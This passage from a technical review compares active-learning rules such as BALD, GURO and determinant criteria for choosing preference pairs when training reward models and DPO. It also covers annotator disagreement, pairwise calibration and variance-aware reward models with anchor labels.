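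| Neglected noisy pairs | Rank pairs by the variance of the predicted probability | The new rule beats BALD, whose pairs show more agreement than random ones |

The causes may also interact. For example, a better posterior might help only after the repeated prompts are removed, so the experiment should include all eight combinations. If a trained reward model generates the labels, as in the test by Gleave and Irving, the true probabilities will be known. The experiment should also measure ordering error, because log-likelihood could miss the effect of neglecting near-ties.

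### Moderate gaps, with a reward model as annotator

More recent studies disagree about which reward gaps the learner should look for. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen and colleagues use a determinant criterion that favours moderate gaps and report tests with prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. They label the pairs with existing reward models instead of people and treat the models' scores as ground truth.

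Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters generated the answers, ten for each training prompt. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts and chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. To evaluate the learned reward model, Shen and colleagues had it rank 500 answers to each test prompt. They measured how well its ranking matched the annotating model's and how highly the annotating model scored the top-ranked answer.

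Both versions of the determinant criterion outperformed entropy sampling, selecting the largest predicted gap, and BatchBALD, a version of BALD that scores a whole batch together. Their results also varied less across five runs. Shen and colleagues present the results as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

The comparison with BatchBALD helps explain BALD's failures. BatchBALD is designed to avoid redundancy, but it performed worse than the determinant criterion, which ranks single pairs almost as BALD does when uncertainty is small. The determinant criterion needs only a normal approximation for the last layer's weights, while BatchBALD needs a Bayesian version of the network. Shen and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why their method is more stable. If so, BALD's measure of information may work well on language-model data once the posterior is good enough.

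Letting the learner compare answers to different prompts made every method more efficient, and entropy sampling gained the most. A reward model can label such pairs because it scores each answer. People might struggle to compare an answer about cooking with one about tax, so the gain may not carry over to human annotators.

### Near-ties, with recorded human choices

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours near-ties whose order is still uncertain. Zhao and Jun tested their simpler method, which selects the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, on human choices from the same Anthropic data. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model. The learner requested labels in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 random train-test splits.

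The method predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design (another name for the determinant criterion) and two other rules. Uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first but almost caught up by the end. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that. Zhao and Jun did not test BALD.

This pattern resembles BALD's plateau in the X-ray experiment. Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal design slowed down because it did not use the labels. However, their formula includes p(1 − p) calculated from the current model, which depends on the labels. The rule was close to BALD if they used that formula, and closer to NormMin, which also ordered the X-rays badly, if they left out the factor. In either case, this result is the closest to the plateau among these experiments, although it measures accuracy on single choices rather than ordering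 error.

They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the picks with two much larger reward models. On average, the near-tie method's picks scored higher than those of every other rule at each of three labelling budgets. Some of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design was smaller than over some other rules.

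Each pair had one recorded choice, so the learner could not settle a near-tie by asking many people about it. It could improve only by learning feature weights that also determine the order of other pairs. The experiment also treated each recorded choice as correct, so if 55% of people would prefer one answer but the annotator preferred the other, the minority choice counted as correct. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model would affect a language model trained with it.

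### Large gaps, with an AI judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) measured both outcomes. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers and the learner chose two of the answers. Another language model, acting as judge, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won.

They used each finished dataset to train a new reward model, which they tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also used each dataset to tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested the tuned model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

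| Rule | Answers it selects for each prompt | Tuned model, average gain | Reward model, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
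| DeltaQwen | One from a large model and one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for tuned models and 0.02 for reward models as significant. They introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select pairs with large gaps and did well on both measures. Models tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

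InfoMax is closely related to GURO. It selects the pairs whose predicted probability has the widest confidence interval. When the interval is narrow, its width is approximately proportional to p(1 − p) times the sum of the two rewards' standard deviations. GURO uses the standard deviation of the gap between the rewards instead of this sum. InfoMax's reward model was only 0.019 better than the one from random selection, just below the threshold, and its tuned model was clearly worse. Every prompt appeared only once, so repeated prompts cannot explain InfoMax's small gain.

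DeltaQwen produced the best tuned model and the worst reward model in the table, which shows how different the needs of reward modelling and tuning can be. It labels the large model's answer as better without consulting a judge. In BALD's terms, a label that is assumed in advance carries no information. The value for DPO must therefore come from the contrast between the two texts and not from discovering which one a judge prefers.

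The tuning method also matters. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection and Double Thompson Sampling did much better than with DPO, though only on large datasets. DeltaQwen did much worse. The two new large-gap rules remained among the best, so their advantage does not depend entirely on DPO.

### Why the advice differs

| Study | Who or what labelled the pairs | What worked best | Measure of success |
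|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | Nothing beat random selection | Accuracy of the reward model |
| Melo and colleagues | People | High BALD scores and varied prompts | Log-likelihood of the preference model |
| *Reviving The Classics* | Existing reward models | Moderate gaps and varied features | Ranking by the reward model |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | People, one recorded choice per pair | Near-ties whose order is in doubt | Accuracy of the reward model and its choice among eight answers |
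| Melikidze and colleagues | One AI judge | Large gaps | Tuned language model and reward model |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when reward modeling and tuning are considered separately. Moderate gaps and near-ties did well in tests of reward models, while the benefit of large gaps was greatest in tuning. A developer who plans to use DPO therefore has little reason to adopt a selection rule only because it produced a more accurate reward model.

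But DeltaUCB also produced a good reward model, whereas selecting the largest gap did poorly in Shen and colleagues' tests. Their largest-gap rule could use up a batch on the extreme answers to a few prompts. DeltaUCB takes one pair from every prompt and adds the learner's uncertainty to its estimate of the gap, so it may explore more widely. The reward models were also tested differently. Shen and colleagues' models had to rank 500 answers from a single language model, many of them probably close in quality, and comparisons with large gaps provide little information about the order of such answers.

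The available answers also differed. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* varied greatly in size, so a learner could almost always find a strong and a weak answer. Answers from a single model differ less in quality. With the recorded human datasets, a learner can't create new pairs, so a rule that works best on pairs with large quality gaps may find few of them.

An AI judge that always chooses the answer with the higher score could settle a near-tie with one label, whereas a 55/45 split among people would take about 268. Rules that select near-ties should therefore work better with such a judge, provided that its small score differences are meaningful. If they mostly reflect arbitrary features of its scoring, the labels will be consistent but not useful, and selecting pairs with large score gaps will be safer.

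One AI judge cannot reproduce a split among people. It might choose the long answer about necklaces over the short one every time, and the data would show complete agreement where people are divided. Running the judge repeatedly would measure only its own inconsistency. Adding other judges may not help much, since the three models in *Whose Gold?* all agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts. A reward model used as the annotator has a similar limit, because it gives each answer one score and so can represent an even split only as a near-tie. The recorded human choices come from people with different views, but there is only one choice per pair, so they don't show whether other people would have chosen differently. An experiment on how selection rules treat contested pairs needs several people's choices for each pair.

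## Experiments in which the disagreement itself is to be learned

When the goal is to predict how annotators will divide, an even split is something to learn rather than an obstacle. Few experiments combine this goal with active selection, and most of those use text classification or numeric prediction tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

### Measuring a split

Pairwise calibration is the name that Halpern and colleagues give to their squared-error measure of predicted shares. If p̂ is the share of people that their weighted reward functions predict will prefer the first answer in a pair, and p* is the true share, the set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if

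E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

The average is taken over prompts and pairs of a language model's answers to them. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Even perfect calibration wouldn't mean that the reward functions match real people, because infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same shares.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed in the set grows only as 1/ε, however large the population. This is because the set can be built from a random sample of people. If each of k people in the sample contributes one reward function, the share among them has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01.

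To find such a set in practice, they trained up to eight reward models in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier ones left. On held-out prompts from four datasets, two to four models were already better calibrated than the best possible single deterministic reward model. That benchmark is easy to beat because a deterministic model in effect predicts 0% or 100%, so its squared error on an evenly split pair is 0.25. A single Bradley-Terry model could predict 50% for that pair and have no error. The experiments used all the available labels, so they don't test any acquisition rule.

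Nobody observes p* directly. With n annotators per pair, the observed share has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/n around the true share, and Halpern and colleagues prove that this adds the same amount to the measured error on average. If people are evenly split on a pair, at least three of MultiPref's four annotators will agree 62.5% of the time, and a perfect model would have an average measured error of 0.0625. Every model's error rises equally, so comparisons between models remain fair, but no model can be expected to have a low measured error on contested pairs.

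Calibrating a model's confidence against the majority label can make it worse at predicting how annotators' votes are split. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, studied GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments in which three to five annotators chose among 28 categories. They trained a Bayesian classifier on the annotators' votes, then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a model more or less confident in all its predictions. This reduced the classifier's calibration error against the majority label from 0.193 to 0.079, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its predictions and the actual votes, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit, rose from 0.490 to 0.528.

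The same correction improved both measures for an ensemble of ordinary classifiers and reduced the distance to 0.470. The Bayesian classifier was therefore closer to the votes than the ensemble only without the correction. When Inoshita and Ueno trained both on majority labels, the Bayesian classifier also did worse than the ensemble on the 28% of comments with the most disagreement, because it gave almost no probability to minority choices.

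### Dividing labels between clear and contested pairs

Suppose that pairs fall into two groups, or strata. People split 90–10 on every pair in the first stratum and 50–50 on every pair in the second, and labels from one stratum give no information about the other. After n labels from a stratum, the estimate of the share p who prefer one option has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.09/n for the first stratum and 0.25/n for the second. To estimate both shares equally well, the learner needs 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, times as many labels from the second stratum as from the first. For example, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 36 labels from the first and 100 from the second.

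Pairwise calibration depends on the average squared error, so equal precision isn't quite the right goal. Dividing the labels in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), or 0.5 to 0.3, minimizes that average. The table compares three ways to divide the same 136 labels, with both strata weighted equally.

| Division | Labels, 90% stratum | Labels, 50% stratum | Standard errors, in points | Average squared error |
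|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 68 | 68 | 3.6 and 6.1 | 0.00250 |
| Equal precision | 36 | 100 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 0.00250 |
| Lowest average error | 51 | 85 | 4.2 and 5.4 | 0.00235 |

BALD would end up with the same number of labels in each stratum here, while GURO, which keeps choosing the pair whose probability is most uncertain, would end up with equally precise estimates. Both reach the same average error, and the best division of labels lowers it by only 6%. The gain is larger when the strata differ more. If agreement in the less contested stratum were 99% instead of 90%, the best division would give the contested stratum five times as many labels as the other and lower the average error by 31%.

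Entropy sampling fails badly at this task. Once it has rough estimates of both shares, it requests every label from the contested stratum, because the entropy there stays near 1 bit however precise the estimate becomes. The estimate for the other stratum therefore stops improving.

In practice, a learner has to estimate the shares from its first labels. The first four answers from an evenly split stratum will be unanimous one time in eight. A learner that estimated the variance from those answers alone would get zero and stop sampling that stratum, so it needs either a prior that allows for disagreement or a minimum number of labels per stratum.

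### More people, or more items?

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, argue that the usual set-up of active learning is wrong for tasks on which people legitimately differ, because it assumes that each item has one true label, that annotators supply it without error, and that every label costs the same. If the first assumption is dropped, they argue, developers should train and evaluate models against distributions of answers, let the learner ask about an item more than once, and choose who answers as well as what to ask. They also reject entropy sampling, because a high-entropy prediction may be correct. Their conceptual paper has no experiments, but the example with two strata supports their objection to entropy sampling.

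It is less clear that each item needs more than one answer. If the same share of annotators would prefer the first response in each of 100 pairs, one answer on each pair gives the learner as much information about that share as 100 answers on a single pair. A model trained on single answers with the usual logarithmic loss also moves towards predicting the share rather than the majority's choice.

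However, one answer per pair cannot show whether people disagree about that pair. Suppose the 100 pairs look alike to the model and 50 of the answers favour the longer text. People may be evenly split on every pair, or they may unanimously prefer the longer text in half the pairs and the shorter text in the rest. A second annotator per pair would distinguish these cases, because the two annotators would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. The model is already right in the first case, but in the second it needs a missing feature that determines which text people prefer.

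*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) tested this trade-off in simulated active learning on two datasets of hate-speech labels. In the first, six people labelled each of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. In the second, at least three of 18 annotators labelled each of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. The classifier has a shared language model and a separate output, or head, for each annotator. With the same number of labels per round, the learner could ask every available annotator about each selected text, or cover more texts by asking one randomly chosen annotator about each. Asking every available annotator generally worked better in preliminary tests. The model's design may partly explain this, since each label directly trains only the head of the annotator who gave it.

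### Looking for splits that the model gets wrong

An entropy-based rule can avoid selecting items with correct 50% predictions if it can compare those predictions with an estimate of annotator disagreement. In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) first train a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree about an item. According to Gruber and colleagues, the learner then requests annotations for the items where this predicted entropy differs most from the entropy of its own prediction.

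Suppose the learner predicts 50% for two items, and the separate model predicts an even split among annotators on the first and 90% agreement on the second. Subtracting the entropy of the predicted split from the entropy of the learner's prediction gives 0 bits for the first item and 0.53 bits for the second, so the learner selects the second. Entropy sampling would score both items equally.

The rule can also find some errors that BALD misses. In the earlier example of an evenly split pair for which every plausible model predicts 80%, the entropies differ by 0.28 bits. The rule would detect this error if the separate model predicted high disagreement on such pairs. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more popular. If the learner predicts that 90% of people prefer A when 90% prefer B, the entropies match and the rule passes over a serious error. The separate model also needs items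 with several labels each before active learning can begin. Wang and Plank report that Baumler and colleagues improved on learning without active selection, but they don't give the size of the improvement.

Wang and Plank's own four selection rules use the annotators' heads. The first, individual entropy, selects the text and annotator for which that annotator's head has the highest entropy. The second, combined entropy, combines the outputs of all the heads and takes the entropy of the result. The third uses the variance of the heads' votes, and the fourth adds the first two scores. Over four runs, combined entropy generally did well on both datasets, while individual entropy did well only on the Gab posts.

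These differences were small compared with the benefit of giving the model one head per annotator. With random selection, the multi-head model predicted the majority label about as well as the best single-output methods, including BALD. It was much better at predicting which texts annotators would disagree about, which Wang and Plank measured by the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the variance of the actual labels. The two results aren't fully comparable, because they measured the single-output model's uncertainty by its confidence in one answer and the multi-head model's by the spread of its heads. Still, the result suggests changing the model before the acquisition rule if the goal is to learn about disagreement. On the Brexit tweets, random selection even predicted disagreement slightly better than the combined entropy did.

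Wang and Plank also report that about 30% of the labels gave results comparable to training on all of them. For example, selecting by vote variance reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses) of 52.3 on the majority label, compared with 55.8 for the full dataset. This saving is relative to labelling everything. Random selection performed about average among the five rules, so much of the saving comes from the later labels adding little under any rule.

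### Does avoiding noise do harm?

If noisy items contain something that the learner must predict, a rule that steers away from them could leave it short of evidence. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tested a possible remedy in *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026). Their acquisition rule adds back a fraction g of the noise:

score = epistemic variance + g × aleatoric variance

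The task was regression, which means predicting a number rather than a choice. Two of the datasets, WeChat and KuaiRec, record how much of a short video people watched, and the third contains Uber rides. The distribution of outcomes often has several peaks, since many people either skip a video at once or watch it to the end. The learner started with 20% of the training data and acquired labels until it had 70%. The outcomes were divided into ten ranges, and the test loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct range. A model that gave all ten ranges the same probability would have a loss of 2.30.

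| Rule | Treatment of noise | KuaiRec | WeChat | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance divided by total variance | Counts against an item | 2.045 | 2.028 | 1.785 |
| Epistemic variance | Ignored | 1.766 | 2.028 | 1.785 |
| Epistemic variance plus g × aleatoric variance | Counts in an item's favour | 1.742 | 2.021 | 1.784 |
| Random, with 43% more labels | None | 1.750 | 2.026 | 1.792 |

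The researchers reasonably call the first rule a version of BALD. For a two-way answer, the total variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio is Var(p)/(p(1 − p)), exactly twice the approximate BALD score for a preference pair. The second rule would rank pairs by Var(p), as BayesGURO does. On KuaiRec, the first rule, which penalizes noise, did far worse than the second, which ignores it. The gap of 0.28 is about 35 times the standard deviation of either result. Ignoring noise also did better than penalizing it in the X-ray experiment, which used a different kind of task. But on WeChat and Uber the two rules performed almost equally, so the penalty does serious harm only on some data.

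The evidence that noise should count in an item's favour is weaker. On KuaiRec, adding the noise term lowered the loss by a further 0.024, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.008. The researchers tried four values of g on each dataset and reported the best, 0.1 for WeChat and 0.2 for the others. They report these comparisons on the test sets, which biases the results in the rule's favour. All four values beat g = 0 on KuaiRec, but 0.3 and 0.5 did not on WeChat. They also say that g = 1, which amounts to sampling by total variance, would waste labels on noise, but the largest value they compared was 0.5.

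They explain the gain by arguing that purely epistemic selection gives the part of the model that predicts noise too few noisy examples to learn from. Their calibration figures support this on WeChat, where the error was 0.0135 for purely epistemic selection and 0.0091 with the noise term. But on KuaiRec, where the loss improved most, the errors were almost the same, at 0.0119 and 0.0120. The explanation also seems to fit the first rule better than the second, because ranking by epistemic variance alone doesn't penalize an item for being noisy.

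Whether any of this carries over to preferences depends on the model. A Bradley-Terry model calculates the noise in an answer from the reward gap, so it has no separate noise estimate that could be left with too little data. Models that predict a variance for each reward do have one, so the argument might hold for them.

The value of g would also need adjusting. With g = 0.2, a pair with a predicted share of 50% and a standard deviation of zero scores 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, even though the learner has nothing left to learn from it. A pair with a predicted share of 90% would score higher only if the standard deviation of that prediction were above 20 percentage points. Such a rule would soon behave like entropy sampling.

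Inoshita and Ueno report a much worse failure of BALD, though noise may have little to do with it. Their learner acquired 500 comments in each of 20 rounds. The three runs ended with the following accuracies on the validation set.

| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | 46.1% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Random selection | 45.6% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| BALD | 29.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% |

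Inoshita and Ueno blame this result on rare categories. The training data contain 14,219 comments labelled neutral but only 77 labelled grief and 111 labelled pride. A classifier is bound to be uncertain about categories with so few examples, and they argue that BALD concentrated on these because its selection rule did not keep batches varied.

They don't test this explanation separately, but the size of the collapse is consistent with it. About a third of the training comments carry the neutral label, so a classifier that always predicted "neutral" would probably have beaten BALD in all three runs. A model is likely to do worse than that only if its training sample badly misrepresented how common each emotion is. Avoiding comments on which annotators disagree would not obviously have this effect alone. Correcting for the distorted sample during training, or balancing the categories in each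 batch, would test this explanation directly.

The result is therefore a reason for caution about using BALD with large batches on unbalanced data, as are the repeated prompts in the language-model experiments. It provides little evidence about learning vote shares, because the active-learning runs measured accuracy on the majority label rather than distance from the votes. The imbalance also has no exact counterpart in preference pairs. The order of the answers is arbitrary, so neither label is rare, though BALD might favor a rare type of prompt in a similar way.

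### Whose answers to collect

A predicted share refers to a particular population, so a learner that samples people unevenly can produce a very precise estimate for the wrong population. Suppose that 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another, that both groups are evenly split on a question, and that the budget is 1,000 labels. If the learner divides the labels in proportion to group size, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the large group, 5 for the small group and 1.6 for the whole population. Giving each group 500 labels lowers the small group's standard error to 2.2 points, but raises the large group's to 2.2 and the population's to 2.0.

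*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice an explicit setting. A language model first predicts what each of many personas (individuals described by a profile) would prefer. The learner can then replace 20% of these predictions with the personas' true answers. A persona's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of its labels, with true answers counted as having no error. The learner maximizes a weighted total of these utilities. One parameter gives a designated group more weight, and a second gives priority to personas whose labels are currently least accurate.

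To estimate what a question is worth, the method compares the original model's prediction, q, with the average prediction of three other language models, μ. The expected squared error that the true answer would remove is

μ(1 − q)² + (1 − μ)q² = (μ − q)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term on the right measures how far the original model is from the others, and the second is the noise in the answer. The noise has full weight, so a comparison scores 0.25 when all the models predict 50%, even though BALD would give it zero. This suits Ding and colleagues' goal of an accurate label for each comparison in the dataset. A model is most likely to get an unpredictable answer wrong, so recording that answer removes the most error, though it may not help the model predict anything else.

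In tests on four collections of synthetic personas, average utility started between 81% and 82%. It rose to about 85% with random questions, to between 86% and 87% with entropy sampling or BAL-PM, and to about 90% with the new method. This measure favours the new method, which chooses questions using an estimate of the squared error that the measure is based on.

A fairer test is whether the labels improve a language model trained on them. Ding and colleagues tested this with DPO, comparing their results with models trained on predictions alone and on true answers alone. Their method, set to favour a designated group and poorly represented personas, achieved 75% to 86% of the possible gain in average utility, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM. However, its average utility was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than BAL-PM's. Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' responses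 by how well they suited the personas. The new method's average rank was 2.30, close to the 2.31 for training on all the true answers and better than entropy sampling (2.65) or random selection (2.75). This comparison covered only 96 cases.

How the question budget was divided had a large effect on the dataset. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, without giving priority to the worst off, that group received more than a third of the questions. Its utility rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average utility fell. Adding a strong priority for poorly represented personas reduced the group's gain and recovered part of the others' loss.

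The effect on the trained language model was far smaller. In two of the collections, four settings of the priorities changed each measure by at most 0.13 percentage points for the personas in the training data, possibly because the model applies what it learns from one persona's answers to similar personas. If so, buying more labels from a group might improve how well a model represents that group by less than the dataset figures suggest.

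Real people may be harder to represent than the personas, whose preferences were synthetic. The learner also revealed existing labels instead of asking anyone, whereas with live annotators it would matter who is available. Wang and Plank note that a model with one head per annotator needs the same people to keep answering for some time, and that its estimates of disagreement may not hold for a different pool. Ding and colleagues' experiments also don't measure pairwise calibration. They score the predictions for each persona separately, so an average utility of 90% doesn't show how accurately the model would predict the share of people who prefer one response to another.

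## Tests of whether a model can tell noise from ignorance

BALD, GURO and the discounted-noise score (epistemic variance plus a fraction of the aleatoric variance) all depend on an estimate of how much of a pair's uncertainty more labels could remove. The learner gets this estimate from its own model, so it can be wrong in either direction. The learner can treat noise as ignorance and request labels that can teach it little more, or treat ignorance as noise and stop requesting labels for pairs it could still learn from.

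### BALD as a forecast

Researchers often treat a BALD score as the part of a pair's uncertainty that enough labels would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the score only estimates this quantity, and can do so poorly when labels are few. Calculating the quantity itself requires the entropy of the learner's prediction after unlimited labels. That entropy is unknown, so BALD substitutes the average entropy of the plausible models' current predictions.

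Suppose a learner has no labels for a pair, can learn nothing about it from other pairs, and considers every share of annotators preferring the first item, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. It predicts 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy over all the possible shares is 0.72 bits, so the BALD score is 0.28 bits. Unlimited labels would remove none of the entropy if annotators are evenly split, and all of it if they are unanimous. The score is right on average over the cases the learner considers possible, but wrong in nearly every one of them. It becomes more accurate with data. For an evenly split pair, it falls to 0.06 bits after ten evenly divided labels and to 0.007 bits after 100.

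The same 0.28 bits is a much better forecast of how much the next answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty. In this example, either answer would lower the entropy of the learner's distribution over the share by exactly 0.28 bits, whatever the true share is.

The paper's simulations found BALD better at short-run than long-run forecasts. They used models simple enough to update exactly. The models learned from between 1 and 1,000 observations, and the results were averaged over 50 random seeds. Both kinds of error shrank as observations accumulated. The models were certain to find the true process eventually, so the errors came entirely from poor forecasts of future data.

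This distinction may explain why BALD beat entropy sampling in the paper's active learning experiments, even though the plain entropy of the prediction was usually a closer estimate of the long-run reduction. A learner that chooses one label at a time needs an estimate of the next label's effect rather than the long-run effect of many labels.

Entropy includes both reducible and irreducible uncertainty, so it can be a good estimate of reducible uncertainty only where labels are nearly deterministic. It would probably be a worse estimate where annotators agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so BALD's advantage over entropy sampling might be larger on preference data. The experiments did not test this.

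### Asking the same noisy question twice

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) extends BALD to batches by scoring the mutual information between the parameters and all of a batch's answers together, which avoids counting overlapping information twice.

When the pool held three slightly different copies of each handwritten-digit image, BALD did worse than random selection in batches of ten, while BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary version of the dataset, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD. The result with copied images makes it more plausible that redundancy caused BALD's poor results on Reddit summaries, as Melo and colleagues suspected.

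In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) argue that BatchBALD still mixes epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) with aleatoric uncertainty (noise). In their example, a model separates two classes along a line, and BatchBALD chooses two points to label. It chooses the same point twice, in a region where labels are noisy. They attribute this to the noise, which reduces the penalty for choosing the same point again.

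The earlier two-model examples show that the noisier the answers are, the less a second answer about the same pair repeats the information in the first. When the models predict 10% and 90%, the first answer gives 0.53 bits of information and the second adds only 0.21. When they predict 40% and 60%, the first gives 0.029 bits and the second adds 0.028.

The remedy that Ober and colleagues propose leaves the answers out of the calculation. Their method, BBB-AL, selects the batch whose predicted probabilities have the greatest joint entropy. If these probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the score of a batch is the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix. For two pairs whose probabilities have variances V₁ and V₂ and a correlation of ρ, this gives

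score = log V₁ + log V₂ + log(1 − ρ²)

The last term falls without limit as ρ approaches 1, so the method never puts the same question in a batch twice. For a batch of one, only log V₁ remains, so the ranking is the same as BayesGURO's.

Ober and colleagues compared BBB-AL with BALD and BatchBALD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with five runs each for batches of 1, 10 and 50. With one label per batch, BBB-AL was slightly more accurate than BALD. For larger batches, it was more accurate than BatchBALD and much faster. Ober and colleagues take the single-label result as support for their view that BALD itself can fail to separate noise from ignorance.

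That interpretation is open to doubt. BatchBALD correctly calculates information about the parameters under its model, and a second answer is informative when answers are noisy and independent. A near-tie on which 55% of people agree takes about 268 answers to settle, so banning repeats within a batch could slow learning. BBB-AL also aims to make the probabilities precise instead of the parameters, which alone could explain its better accuracy. Repeating a question is clearly a mistake when the same annotator would give the same answer again, and it is impossible when each pair has only one recorded answer, as in many preference datasets.

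### One prediction, several explanations

*Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves that, for models that predict a number, even a perfect prediction does not show how much of the uncertainty is noise. If the prediction is a normal distribution with a variance of 1, it would be identical whether noise accounted for 0.1 of that variance and ignorance for 0.9, or the other way round. Training a model only to predict well therefore does not push it towards the right division.

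A preference model that outputs only a probability has the same problem, but a forecast of two annotators' answers to the same pair would reveal more. If every plausible model predicts 50%, the two annotators should agree half the time. If half the models predict 5% and half predict 95%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the expected agreement rate is 90.5%.

Bergna and colleagues trained their models on synthetic tasks. The program that generated each task also supplied the noise-free value and the noise level, and the models learned to predict the two separately. Learners that chose experiments by epistemic uncertainty alone usually did better than matched learners that used total uncertainty. The gains were clearest on eight hyperparameter-tuning benchmarks and smaller on five synthetic problems. Nobody can look up a human annotator's noise-free preference, so preference models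 need another source of this information.

They also have a further ambiguity to resolve. Some reward models give each response a mean reward, r, and a standard deviation, s, which describes how much people's valuations of the response vary. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability depends only on the ratio, so if 52% of people prefer the better response, the means could be 0.07 apart with standard deviations of 1, or 1 apart with standard deviations of 14. The responses are nearly equal on one explanation. On the other, one response is clearly better on average, but people differ enormously about both. An observed 50% split would not rule out either of these, because ten people will divide five to five about a quarter of the time when the true share is 52%. It could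 also come from two responses with exactly equal means.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This alone does not harm ranking, because it only changes the units.

A shortage of comparisons is a bigger practical difficulty. Once the units are fixed, k responses to a prompt have 2k − 2 unknown means and standard deviations, and comparing every pair gives k(k − 1)/2 shares. With two or three responses, there are fewer shares than unknowns. With only two, the model has to rely on what similar responses to other prompts have in common.

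### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for individual responses. One records whether the response's quality passes a low threshold, τ₁, and the other whether it passes a higher threshold, τ₂. Together they amount to a grade of bad, normal or good. If a share q₁ of judgments passes the low threshold and a share q₂ passes the high one, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = τ₁ + sΦ⁻¹(q₁)

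With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would be graded normal 68% of the time. If the standard deviation were 14, only 6% of its grades would be normal, and the rest would be split evenly between good and bad. The grades therefore distinguish between the two explanations of the 52% share.

Fang and colleagues tested the method by training reward models on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. They used the share of annotators who preferred each response as the label. The table shows results for two of the datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter model and anchor labels from one language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the preferred response.

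| Training data | Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

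Adding a variance without anchors made little difference, which fits the argument that comparisons alone do not determine the variance. With anchors, accuracy on RewardBench was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with Bradley-Terry. On PPE-P, the differences were small, and the MultiPref model with anchors was slightly worse than Bradley-Terry. Anchors also weakened a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. In a test with a smaller model, using half of the anchor labels gave nearly the full benefit.

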